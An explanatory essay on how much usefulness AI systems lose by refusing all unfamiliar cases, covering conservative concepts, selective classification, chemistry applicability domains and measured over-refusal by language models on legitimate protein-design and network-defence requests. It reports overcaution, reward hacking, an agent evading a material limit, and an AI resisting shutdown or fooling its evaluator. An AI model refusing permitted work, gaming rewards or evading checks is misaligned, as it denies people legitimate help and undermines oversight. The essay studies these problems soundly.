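# Usefulness Lost When Capable AI Systems Refuse All Unfamiliar Situations

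## What it means to refuse unfamiliar cases

Machine-learning systems learn rules from examples, such as labeled pictures or scored answers. Training adjusts the system until its outputs match the examples. Once deployed, the system eventually receives an atypical input, which is a case unlike the training examples by some stated measure of similarity. The examples give little guidance about what the system's makers wanted for such inputs.

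AI safety researchers have studied abstention, which means declining to classify, answer or act. The strictest version, full conservatism, is to abstain on every atypical input. This would prevent many accidents, but critics object that it would also make a capable system nearly useless, because new science and engineering consist largely of cases nobody has seen before.

### How optimization finds strange cases

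The trouble starts when a system goes beyond labeling things and searches for whatever scores best under a rule it has learned. In an early example, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, with pictures of smiling people as the training examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the Alignment Forum website, explains why a system would do this without malice. Smaller faces allow more of them to fit into a given amount of matter, so the plan with the most faces also has the smallest ones. Nobody thought to specify a size because every face in the training pictures belonged to a person.

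The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. Because the objective ignores those variables, the optimizer will change them by any amount for even a slight gain in the score. If people care about one of them, the result may be very bad.

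An ambiguous rule does more damage when a system picks the highest-scoring option the rule allows. That option tends to be extreme, whereas a random choice would often be ordinary. According to *Edge instantiation*, this tendency gets worse with ability because a stronger system searches options that a weaker one never reaches, so early tests can look fine. Forbidding odd results one at a time does not help much. In the article's example, an agent ordered to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to carry the water. A list of bans will always have gaps, which is the argument for a general rule about unfamiliarity.

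Molecular smiley faces are a thought experiment, and the recorded cases are milder. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless one, in which the company unintentionally rewarded its models for mentioning goblins while training them to offer a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward signal for that style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit spread to answers in other styles.

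*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the worry more directly. It converts a set of small test environments into text, in which the agent sees a reward but not the safety objective. Without any training on the task, frontier models earned high reward but fell short on the safety objective. Training them directly on the reward increased it, but safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

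### Seven numbers and four rules

*Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky's entry on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates the problem with a simple example. Someone has a class of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit those answers, but they classify new numbers differently.

| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 that it accepts | 7 | 9 | 23 |
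|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | no | no | no |

Each of the four is a data-consistent hypothesis, meaning a candidate rule that fits every training example so far, and the seven answers alone can't determine which one is right. A learner that looks for the simplest rule will settle on "odd". That rule accepts −1 and also 9 to the power 999, which has 954 digits and shares little with 13 except being odd. The bare list has the opposite problem, since it will never accept a new number.

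Yudkowsky's remedy is a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that fits the examples and as few other things as possible. For the seven numbers, the rule could be the odd numbers from 3 to 19, or the primes from 3 to 19, which is slightly narrower but slightly more complicated. The definition does not specify how much simplicity to trade for narrowness.

People seem to learn in roughly this way. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum showed eight subjects a few numbers from a class and asked how likely other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, the subjects overwhelmingly settled on powers of two, although "even numbers" fits just as well. Tenenbaum explains this with a size principle. The probability of drawing n particular examples at random from a class with h members is (1/h)ⁿ, so each additional example that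 fits both a small class and a large one favors the small one more. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so four examples favor the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

If Yudkowsky's four yes answers count as random draws, the same arithmetic favors the primes from 3 to 19 over all odd numbers up to 100 by about 2,600 to 1, but over the odd numbers from 3 to 19 by less than 3 to 1. It favors the list of four numbers alone over the primes by about 9 to 1. The examples therefore favor the narrowest rule, and only a prior preference for simple rules keeps the learner from memorizing them. Tenenbaum also tested a learner that always chooses the narrowest rule it knows that fits the examples. It was too cautious after a single example and when no simple mathematical rule fit. It accounted for 47% of the variation in people's judgments, against 91%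 for a model that averages over many rules, weighted by their probability. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found similar overcaution in o1-mini, an OpenAI model now well out of date. After one example, it rarely accepted any number except the one it had seen.

### Screwdrivers, burritos and plans

The same two errors occur when a system has to make things. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a system that studies 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to produce screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it will include extremely tiny ones, which may be cheaper and easier to make. A kilogram of steel yields ten screwdrivers of 100 grams or a million of one milligram, and a system that maximizes the count would make the million.

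A concept that is too narrow includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. The system cannot copy any of them to the full precision of the scan, so it may report that it cannot make a new one. The operators want something in between, a fairly average screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues admit that they do not yet know what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts form a natural class. They suggest one possible definition, the set of unambiguously positive cases.

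These errors need not be equally bad. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a conservative system that may reject some good sandwiches but avoids making a toxic one. Losing a few good sandwiches is clearly worth it to avoid a toxic one, but whether the same caution is worthwhile in a research laboratory depends on how many good options the system rejects and how good they are.

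In Arbital's burrito example, a system sees five burritos and five other objects, and must then make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. Its concept of a burrito has to be broad enough to include burritos that aren't molecular copies of the first five, but narrow enough to exclude any that contain botulinum toxin. A designer who used negative examples to exclude poison would have to think of every poison in advance, because a rule that excludes botulinum may still allow ricin, and a rule that excludes both may allow radioactive iodine. A conservative concept relies instead on the positive examples, none of which contained poison, so a poisonous burrito is already unlike them.

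Refusing unfamiliar cases only works if the concept describes the burrito itself and not the camera's image of it, as Yudkowsky points out, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. It also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A trace of toxin changes very little of a burrito by weight, so the measure has to treat that small difference as very important. The knowledge that it matters has to come from a person or from something in the training.

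The idea applies to how a system makes something as well as what it makes. A conservative plan for a burrito is to buy ingredients at a store and cook them, because that is how burritos are usually made. Building nanomachines to assemble one is a non-conservative plan, even if the burrito is the same. In another of Arbital's scenarios, an agent in a computer game has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but it stays on the ground because the human players in its examples did.

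Yudkowsky writes that conservatism is not meant to cripple the system. If the nanomachine has real advantages, such as fewer side effects, the system can flag that step and ask the user to check it. He also doubts that conservatism is safe by itself, since a powerful search will look for loopholes in the definition of "conservative" as it would in any other.

### Coverage and the error rate

Coverage, the share of cases on which a system acts without abstaining or asking, measures how much a refusing system still does. The error rate on those cases measures how well it does it. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both for classifiers that may decline to answer. If g(x) is the probability that the classifier answers case x, coverage is the average of g(x) over the cases that come up. The error rate is the average of loss times g(x),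 divided by coverage, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases, of which 300 are unfamiliar. If it answers all 1,000, it makes 100 errors, 80 on the unfamiliar cases and 20 on the rest, for an error rate of 10% at 100% coverage. If it refuses the 300 unfamiliar cases, coverage falls to 70% and the error rate on the cases it answers falls to 20 in 700, or about 2.9%. Refusing avoids 80 errors but also withholds 220 answers that would have been right.

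An ideal selector helps show how much of that loss was necessary. It accepts cases strictly in order of how likely the classifier is to be right, and Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with it in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If every error is avoidable in principle, the ideal selector makes no mistakes until coverage exceeds the classifier's overall accuracy. The classifier in the example is 90% accurate, so the ideal selector would refuse only the 100 wrong answers. Refusing every unfamiliar case does much worse on both coverage and errors, because the classifier gets some unfamiliar cases right and some familiar ones wrong. No real selector matches the ideal, partly because data can change after training, according to Rabanser and Papernot.

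A low error rate is no achievement without coverage, since a classifier that rejects everything trivially has zero error, as El-Yaniv and Wiener observe. (Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy to zero in this case, where it would otherwise be zero divided by zero.) Coverage depends as much on the stream of cases as on the system, so a figure from routine work may be a poor guide to research. The error rate also counts a misspelled label the same as a poisoned burrito. Taylor and colleagues have in mind a guarantee of no significant mistakes after some initial period, which is far more demanding than an error rate of 2.9%.

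### Three policies and the question between them

Under full conservatism, a system abstains on every atypical input, whatever the learned rule implies. The opposite policy, unchecked extrapolation, applies the learned rule to every input, however unfamiliar. This gives full coverage, but it also lets through the 954-digit number and the one-milligram screwdriver. Under ambiguity-based deferral, the system acts where all plausible hypotheses agree and asks where they disagree.

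Deferral and full conservatism can each answer cases that the other would not, so deferral is not simply a milder form of full conservatism. The largest number in the examples was 28, so full conservatism abstains on 1,000,000 under any measure of familiarity based on size. But all four rules reject 1,000,000, so a deferring system that considers only those four can answer no without asking anyone. Full conservatism would probably answer for 7, which lies among the examples, while the deferring system asks because the four rules disagree about it.

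Yudkowsky's conservative concepts are not quite full conservatism either. The rule "primes from 3 to 19" excludes 23, whereas a fully conservative system would give no answer about 23. For a system deciding what to make, the effect is the same, because it doesn't make the thing in either case. His version also includes flagged steps and user checks, which make it less strict than a flat refusal, and the complaint about uselessness applies most directly to flat refusal.

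Ambiguity-based deferral, in which a system asks for help only where its plausible hypotheses disagree, is the obvious candidate for a middle course. It is unclear whether such a system could do enough new science, engineering and planning to be worth using, and still stop before the mistakes that refusal was meant to prevent. It would also have to do this with little enough overhead that developers with competitors keep the safeguard switched on.

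## Why refusal costs more as tasks get harder

The complaint that full conservatism makes a capable system useless rests on three premises:

1. Much of the value of a capable system lies in results that nobody has produced before.
2. Those results, or the plans that lead to them, are usually atypical inputs.
3. Unfamiliarity alone does not show which unfamiliar results are good and which are bad.

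If all three are true, a system that abstains on every atypical input avoids bad results but also loses the good ones, which are much of the reason for having it.

The first premise is hard to deny for a system built to do research. Taylor and colleagues call the ability to solve problems in surprising ways "a feature, not a bug". They imagine a team that wants plans for curing Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but not one to multiply robotic laboratories that experiment quickly and harm the biosphere. A remedy that worked would be just as new as the laboratories, so a strict enough rule against anything unfamiliar would block both.

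The third premise needs some care, because unfamiliarity is some evidence that an answer will be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system was wrong on 27% of the unfamiliar cases and 3% of the rest. But the rule can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it also discards the 73% of unfamiliar cases that the system would have answered correctly.

The second premise is more plausible for harder tasks, because they tend to involve more features, more steps and more searching.

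### Inputs with many features

Suppose an experiment has 100 independent features, such as its temperature, its pressure and the purity of each ingredient, and each feature is ordinary 99% of the time. All 100 are ordinary in only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of experiments. With 500 features the figure is 0.7%, so a system that abstains whenever any feature is unusual will refuse almost every experiment, even if nothing about the work has changed since training.

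In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost surely never fall inside the convex hull of the training set, the region that contains every possible blend of the examples. Modern systems handle many such points well, so being outside the hull is poor evidence that a system will get a case wrong. A system that refused every case outside the hull would answer almost no new cases.

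Real features are not independent, though, so many more experiments pass. If the 500 features fall into ten blocks, and the features in a block are always ordinary or unusual together, 90% of experiments pass. Photographs have similar structure. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares ordinary photographs with versions whose pixels are in random order. New images of both kinds fall outside the convex hull of the training set, but the real photographs lie much closer to it. A rule based on distance from the hull could therefore accept many inputs that a strict inside-or-outside rule would refuse.

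A designer could also loosen the test on each feature. For 99% of ordinary inputs to pass with 500 independent features, the test can flag each feature only about once in 50,000 cases, instead of once in 100. If the features follow a bell curve, this moves the limit from 2.6 standard deviations to 4.3. But a single dangerous oddity, like the trace of toxin in the burrito, then has to be much larger before the system detects it.

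Better perception can make the problem worse. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system that lacks the precise shades of paint to copy a screwdriver exactly will see every screwdriver it could make as new, so someone has to decide that the shade doesn't matter.

### Long plans

If a system has a 2% chance of refusing each step of a plan, independently of the other steps, and a single refusal stops the plan, then about 13% of 100-step plans finish (0.98¹⁰⁰). About half of 34-step plans finish, and under 2% of 200-step plans do. For half of 100-step plans to finish, the refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.7% per step, and for half of 1,000-step plans, to about 0.07%.

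*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to failures instead of refusals, using data from the research organization METR. METR had tested AI agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and recorded how long each took a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fit the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

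Refusals probably aren't independent either, because some plans are unfamiliar throughout. Suppose nine plans in ten are routine, with a refusal rate of 0.5% per step, and the tenth is unusual, with a rate of 15.5%. The average rate is still 2%, but now 55% of 100-step plans finish instead of 13%. Only the routine plans benefit, with about 61% of them finishing. Practically none of the unusual plans finish, and those are the ones the first premise is about.

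Anyone who measures refusals should therefore look at which plans finish as well as how many. A similar problem has come up in research on failures. Ord noted in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on, even if it were constant within every task. In February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining rate for every model, Ord stopped treating the rate as constant in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao (2026) then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve alone cannot establish a decline, because a mixture of tasks with constant rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. With METR's repeated runs, and under assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao found evidence against a declining rate for five frontier models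 in one data release. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times.

These figures assume that a refusal ends the plan. If the system instead finds an acceptable substitute for three out of four of the steps it refuses, the effective refusal rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and 61% of 100-step plans finish.

### Searching for the best option

Harder tasks also tend to involve more searching, and a search for the best option picks out unusual ones. Suppose a system compares 1,000 designs, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are not. Both groups have an average score of 50, but the standard deviation is 10 points for the familiar designs and 20 for the unfamiliar ones, since nobody has yet weeded out the failures or copied the successes. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best familiar design will score about 82 on average and the best unfamiliar one about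 100. The rule removes only a tenth of the candidates, but it removes the winner nearly every time. (If both groups had the same spread, it would remove the winner only a tenth of the time, so a lot depends on whether unfamiliar designs really do vary more.)

But these scores come from the learned rule. A design might score 100 because it is a real improvement, or because the rule leaves out something people care about, as with the molecular smiley faces. Both kinds of design are unfamiliar and score highly, so neither property tells them apart. The search therefore increases both the usefulness lost by refusing and the need to refuse.

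### Can the rule be less strict?

One reply is that a new plan can consist entirely of familiar steps. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a conservative plan as one whose elements resemble those of plans people approved earlier. Fifty approved laboratory procedures allow nearly 10¹⁷ different ten-step sequences, and a chemist using only standard reactions can still make a molecule that nobody has made before.

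Familiar steps can still be unsafe in combination. Household bleach and ammonia are both familiar, but mixing them produces toxic gas. If the system must also check whether combinations are familiar, long sequences become unfamiliar again, and it has to refuse most of them.

Yudkowsky's version of the smile example shows that avoiding unfamiliar actions can fail to prevent harm and can also block useful work. A conservative planner with the goal of producing smiles might give people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones, and breed humans through ordinary pregnancy instead of synthesizing living heads. Yudkowsky says this is closer to the intended goal than tiny molecular faces, but not a solution. The result is still terrible, even though every step has a precedent. A ban on inventing new drugs would also be a serious loss if the task were to find a treatment for Parkinson's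 disease.

Another reply is that the system should judge similarity only on relevant features. If only ten of the 500 features count, 90% of ordinary experiments pass even when the features are independent. Taylor and colleagues suggest something like this, in which a system compresses its examples to their important features and then makes new things that need to match only on those features. They aren't sure this gets rid of strange edge cases, because the compression program may itself accept weird objects as matches. The approach also leaves the other 490 features free, and Russell warned that an optimizer pushes free variables to extremes. If weight is not on the list, the system could again make a one-milligram screwdriver. Finding out which features are relevant is also part of the work in new research.

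It may also be that many tasks need little novelty. Yudkowsky proposed conservatism for systems that carry out limited tasks for a user, not for ones that pursue open-ended goals. Making a sixth burrito requires no discoveries, so the first premise is false of such work. But this reply concedes that the argument holds for harder tasks, such as designing a new kind of jet engine, where a very capable system would be worth the most.

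Yudkowsky did not want conservatism to cripple the system. He meant it to catch steps that other safeguards miss. For example, if a measure of side effects had a loophole, a system might plan to turn all the matter within reach into pink cars, but taking stars apart for materials would be unusual enough that the system would not do it automatically. A rule meant to catch such steps can be quite loose, since taking stars apart is much stranger than using an untried alloy. If the system flags unusual steps for a user, part of the lost usefulness is time spent waiting for people to respond. Loosening the rule keeps the system from being useless, but it means giving up full conservatism.

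Developers could try to judge danger directly instead of loosening the measure of novelty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every possible input. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI an opportunity to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown. Image classifiers misclassify specially constructed pictures that would never fool a person, yet they can be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike the training examples. On this view, unsupervised access to its own controls would be a reason for an AI to stop, but an unfamiliar protein would not.

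This would keep most of the value that a novelty rule loses. It also assumes that someone can recognize or remove the dangerous opportunities in situations nobody has seen, whereas a novelty rule was attractive because it didn't require that. Carlsmith accepts that getting good behavior to carry over to new inputs remains a challenge, and that constraints have drawbacks too, since an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money, other things being equal.

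### Leaving caution to the learner

In a discussion on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) raised a different objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. Christiano argued that researchers may not need to build in caution, because a learning algorithm can work out for itself how cautious to be.

Christiano separates two situations. In one, people hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases in the way they intended, and Christiano feels "hopeless" about that. In the other, people have an evaluator, a process they can run to determine whether something is a burrito, and the only worry is that the AI will make mistakes. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an agent rewarded for satisfying the evaluator can learn it and earn a high reward by sticking to definite burritos. The agent then has a reason to avoid doubtful cases even if nobody has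 defined a conservative concept.

This would let the learner be cautious while losing less usefulness, because it would not have to treat everything unfamiliar alike. It could try a new filling when the evidence was good and avoid one when it was not. But this depends on having a good enough evaluator, which Christiano said would require solving a number of big research problems.

Yudkowsky asked whether the argument assumed a rating machine that the AI could not seize, or fool with poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the evaluator has to be. If it only has to be modestly more capable than the AI, the extra resources it needs may be manageable, since it doesn't have to check everything. An evaluator that uses 50 times the AI's resources but runs on 1% of cases adds, on average, half the AI's own resource use. Christiano thought a modestly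 more capable evaluator would probably be enough, but he was not certain. He said the biggest open problem for the approach was finding a strategy that lets the evaluator win.

The disagreement matters most for new science. An evaluator can taste a burrito or test it for poison, but it is much harder to say how anyone would determine whether a new kind of reactor is safe before building it. Checking 1% of cases may be enough to teach a learner good habits, but it is not enough if one mistake in the other 99% would be a disaster. So Christiano's case is strong where people can check results and survive errors, and weaker elsewhere.

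### Does the refused region shrink?

A system that abstains a lot at first might need to abstain less as people label more examples. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv prove an upper bound on the share of cases rejected by a classifier that may decline to answer. The bound shrinks as labels accumulate, at a rate that depends on how widely the good candidate rules disagree with one another. In the most favorable case, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

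A system can need far more labels to learn a task if it must never be wrong. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, study a learner that may answer "I don't know" but may not make mistakes. It has to learn a very simple rule, a flat boundary with positive cases on one side and negative ones on the other. When the cases have d features and are spread evenly through a ball, the number of labels the learner needs to reduce the share of refused cases to ε grows roughly as (1/ε) to the power (d + 1)/2.

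Halving the share of cases the cautious learner refuses therefore takes about 4 times as many labels with three features, 1,000 times as many with 19, and a million billion times as many with 99. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs only about twice as many examples to halve its error rate, whatever the number of features. Letting the cautious learner choose which cases to ask about barely helps.

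A learner needs fewer queries if it can also ask which of two cases lies further toward the positive side. The number of queries then grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of features, provided the cases are reasonably well spread out. An expert who can't say whether a new compound is safe may still be able to say which of two compounds is riskier. Asking for comparisons as well as labels can therefore avoid some of the extra queries that caution requires.

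These results assume that new cases keep coming from the same source as the old ones. Taylor and colleagues note that this assumption fails when the cases depend on what the system does. They imagine a classifier that distinguishes Soviet tanks from American ones, until the Soviets learn about it and start disguising their tanks. In research, the system's work also changes the cases it faces later, even without an opponent. A system that discovers a new material then has to work out how to cut, join and dispose of it, and these questions did not exist when people labeled the examples.

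The refused region shrinks only if mentors settle unfamiliar cases faster than the system's work raises new ones. If mentors can settle 100 kinds of unfamiliar case a month and the work raises 60 new ones, the backlog falls by 40 a month. If the system works twice as fast, it raises 120, and the backlog grows by 20. The region should shrink to a tolerable size for sorting mail or reading standard X-rays, but it may never do so for open-ended research, and a more capable system makes that outcome more likely.

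### Usefulness lost and harm avoided

Refusing can still be the right choice even when it loses a lot of usefulness, if it avoids a larger harm. Let p be the chance that acting on an unfamiliar case goes wrong, h the harm if it does, and v the value if it goes right. Refusing is better on average when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × v.

In the example of 1,000 cases, refusing the 300 unfamiliar ones avoids 80 errors but gives up 220 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an average error does more than 2.75 times as much harm as a right answer does good. An error that leads to poisoned food would easily do that much harm, but a wrong suggestion that a scientist can test in an afternoon probably would not. If only one unfamiliar case in 10,000 goes wrong, the harm must be about 10,000 times the value of a right answer to justify refusing. A new pathogen could easily do that much harm,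 but a bad circuit design that fails in simulation would do far less.

The real weakness of full conservatism is that it gives the same answer in all of these cases. Harder tasks raise v, because the results are worth more, but they can also raise p and h. The objection is therefore strongest for work in which people can easily check results and undo mistakes, and weakest for irreversible actions.

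Nobody knows p for a case unlike any before it. Being 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 consecutive trials without an accident, and by then the case would be familiar. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution when h is enormous, but when h is small, acting is still better than refusing, even with a pessimistic guess about p.

More refined forms of caution face the same tradeoff. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes an agent with an adjustable level of pessimism about what it has not seen. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to outperform its human mentor. michaelcohen admits to not knowing how useful the agent would be at a level where people could be confident that it was safe. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says it is unclear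 whether any method that ignores what people value could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

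## Measured losses in science and engineering

Chemists have long used a mild form of full conservatism. To avoid making and testing every candidate drug, they train models that predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Each model has an applicability domain, the range of molecules similar enough to the training set for chemists to trust the predictions. *Chemometric modeling of odor threshold property of diverse aroma components of wine* quotes a standard definition under which a model should ideally predict only within its domain, "by interpolation not extrapolation".

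### Molecules outside the domain

*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* presents a model for drugs that block thrombin, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. To compare two molecules, it lists the small structural fragments in each and divides the number they share by the total number of different fragments in the pair. If two molecules have 60 and 70 fragments and share 50, their similarity is 50/80, or about 0.63. A new molecule falls inside the domain if its similarity to the closest known one is about 0.41 or higher.

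Of 1,038 test compounds, 962 (93%) fell inside. For those, the predictions accounted for 60% of the variation in how strongly the compounds blocked thrombin. For the 76 outside, the predictions accounted for none of the variation and were no better than guessing the average every time, so abstaining on them loses almost nothing.

A stricter rule that refused the less similar half of the test compounds would lose more, discarding 519 predictions, many of them still informative. The predictions accounted for 26% of the variation in the least similar quarter, 49% in the next, and 73% and 75% in the two most similar quarters.

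Performance declines less in toxicity models. *ToxLens* (2026) measures how often a model scores a toxic molecule higher than a harmless one, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The average was 86% for the quarter of molecules most similar to the training set and 77% for the least similar quarter. The model therefore kept three quarters of its advantage over guessing on the molecules that would be refused first under a novelty rule. The decline was steep for estrogen receptor binding but small for the Ames test, which detects chemicals that cause mutations, so a single cut-off for every kind of toxicity would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

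In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, 13 of 212 test compounds fell outside the model's domain. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 9 for those 13 and less than 3 for the rest. But four of the 13 counted as outside only because their predictions were badly wrong, which nobody can know before measuring the molecule, so the comparison is partly circular.

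A search for new drugs would probably lose a larger share of molecules than the 6% or 7% lost in these tests. Chemists had already made and measured all of the test compounds, while a drug search deliberately looks at less familiar ones.

The loss also depends on how people set up the rule. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) notes that users can set the cut-off by hand, and that error rises with distance only on average, so some molecules inside a domain have larger errors than some outside it. In *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026), a similarity measure that accounts for a molecule's geometry reduced error more than the other measures compared in five of seven tasks when the model predicted only the closest molecules. More training data also helps. *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification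 for Materials Property Prediction Models* (2023) compares domains from training sets of 20,229, 9,933 and 1,117 molecules. When all three accepted the same number of new molecules, predictions were significantly more accurate with the two larger sets.

*PROFIS*, a method for designing molecules, distinguishes two reasons why a classifier's prediction may be unreliable: the molecule may be far from the training examples, or it may be close to the boundary between the classifier's two answers. A novelty rule misses the second kind, since a familiar molecule can still be near the boundary. *PROFIS* nevertheless relies on distance as the warning sign, because it searches for the molecules that the classifier is most confident about, and the search itself pushes confidence up.

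When a model declines to give a prediction, a chemist can still make the molecule and test it. The loss is larger when the model chooses the designs itself, because a design it refuses to consider never reaches the laboratory.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Engineers often have to improve a design using only records of earlier ones, because building and testing a new aircraft or molecule is slow and expensive. *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes the usual approach, offline model-based optimization. The system trains a surrogate model on a fixed set of past designs and their scores, so that it can predict the score of a new design. It then adjusts a design step by step to raise the predicted score. The true score is unknown until someone builds and tests the design.

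As with the molecular smiley faces, the search tends to end at an unfamiliar design that the surrogate overrates. Trabucco, Kumar, Geng and Levine proposed a remedy in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). During training, their method starts from recorded designs and searches for unfamiliar ones that the surrogate rates highly. Training then minimizes the following sum:

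prediction error on recorded designs + α × (average prediction for the unfamiliar designs − average prediction for the recorded ones)

A larger α lowers the predictions for unfamiliar designs more. An unfamiliar design can still be chosen, but only if the records support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025), which adds such a penalty to a model for quantum computers, reports that the technique has already helped on ordinary computers.

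A simplified example shows the effect of a stronger or weaker penalty. Suppose the best recorded design scores 50, and the surrogate predicts 10 more points for every unit of distance from it. In reality the gains fall off, and moving x units changes the score by 10x − 2x². If the system subtracts a penalty of λx² from the predicted score, it chooses the design at x = 5/λ.

| Penalty strength (λ) | Distance of the chosen design | True score |
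|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | −50 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 54.5 |
| No departure allowed | 0 | 50 |

The best penalty is 2, which gains 12.5 points. A penalty of 5 keeps 8 of those points, and 10 keeps 4.5. The last row shows full conservatism, where the system can only repeat the best design it already has. Too strong a penalty loses at most 12.5 points here, but the damage from too weak a penalty has no limit. An engineer unsure of the right strength should therefore err on the strong side, since even a penalty that is too strong is much better than forbidding new designs.

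The right penalty strength depends on how quickly the true score falls off beyond the records, which an engineer can learn from real tests but not from the records themselves. An engineer who built and tested the designs for penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 in that order, stopping when the score dropped, would find the best design in the table after four tests. This only works if testing a bad design does no harm.

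Knowing how a design works can also reduce the loss. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* mentions methods that use the known structure of the score. For example, if a machine's score is the sum of the scores of two independent parts, and the records cover 100 versions of each, the system can reliably choose among 10,000 combinations, even though nobody has built most of them. Another option is to propose several different designs, and *Diversity By Design* makes diversity an explicit goal of the search. If each design has a 25% chance of working, and they fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten will work.

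### Safeguards that refuse researchers

Companies that offer language models have tried refusal on a much larger scale, and others have measured how often it stops legitimate research. But these safeguards respond to a request's topic, not its novelty. A routine question about a well-known toxin may trigger one, while a request for a new theorem in geometry won't. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about full conservatism. They show what can happen when a system refuses requests because of a feature that merely tends to accompany danger.

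In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three that differed mainly in the target. In one group, the first request was for a protein that would bind to EGFR, an ordinary human protein, the second for one that would bind to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third for one that would bind to a bacterial toxin. Models refused 20% of the trials with harmless human targets. The rate was 91.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 76.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less. All three companies have since released newer models. The requests came from templates, so real researchers might see higher or lower rates.

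Much of the loss in this test was avoidable, because more refusals did not always mean better protection. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so its successor, Opus 4.7, could not improve on that. Yet refusals of harmless requests rose from 33% with Opus 4.6 to 77% with Opus 4.7. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the requests about the most dangerous targets and only 3% of the harmless ones. It also refused all of a separate set of 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse.

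Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop a chain of automated steps. When the targets were harmless, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 39% to design a new protein and 48% to design its sequence. If those refusals were independent, 28% of projects that needed all three steps would finish.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All of the prompts were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The models refused most often when the task most resembled an attack. They refused 44% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34% of requests for help analyzing malicious software, but no requests for help reading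 logs.

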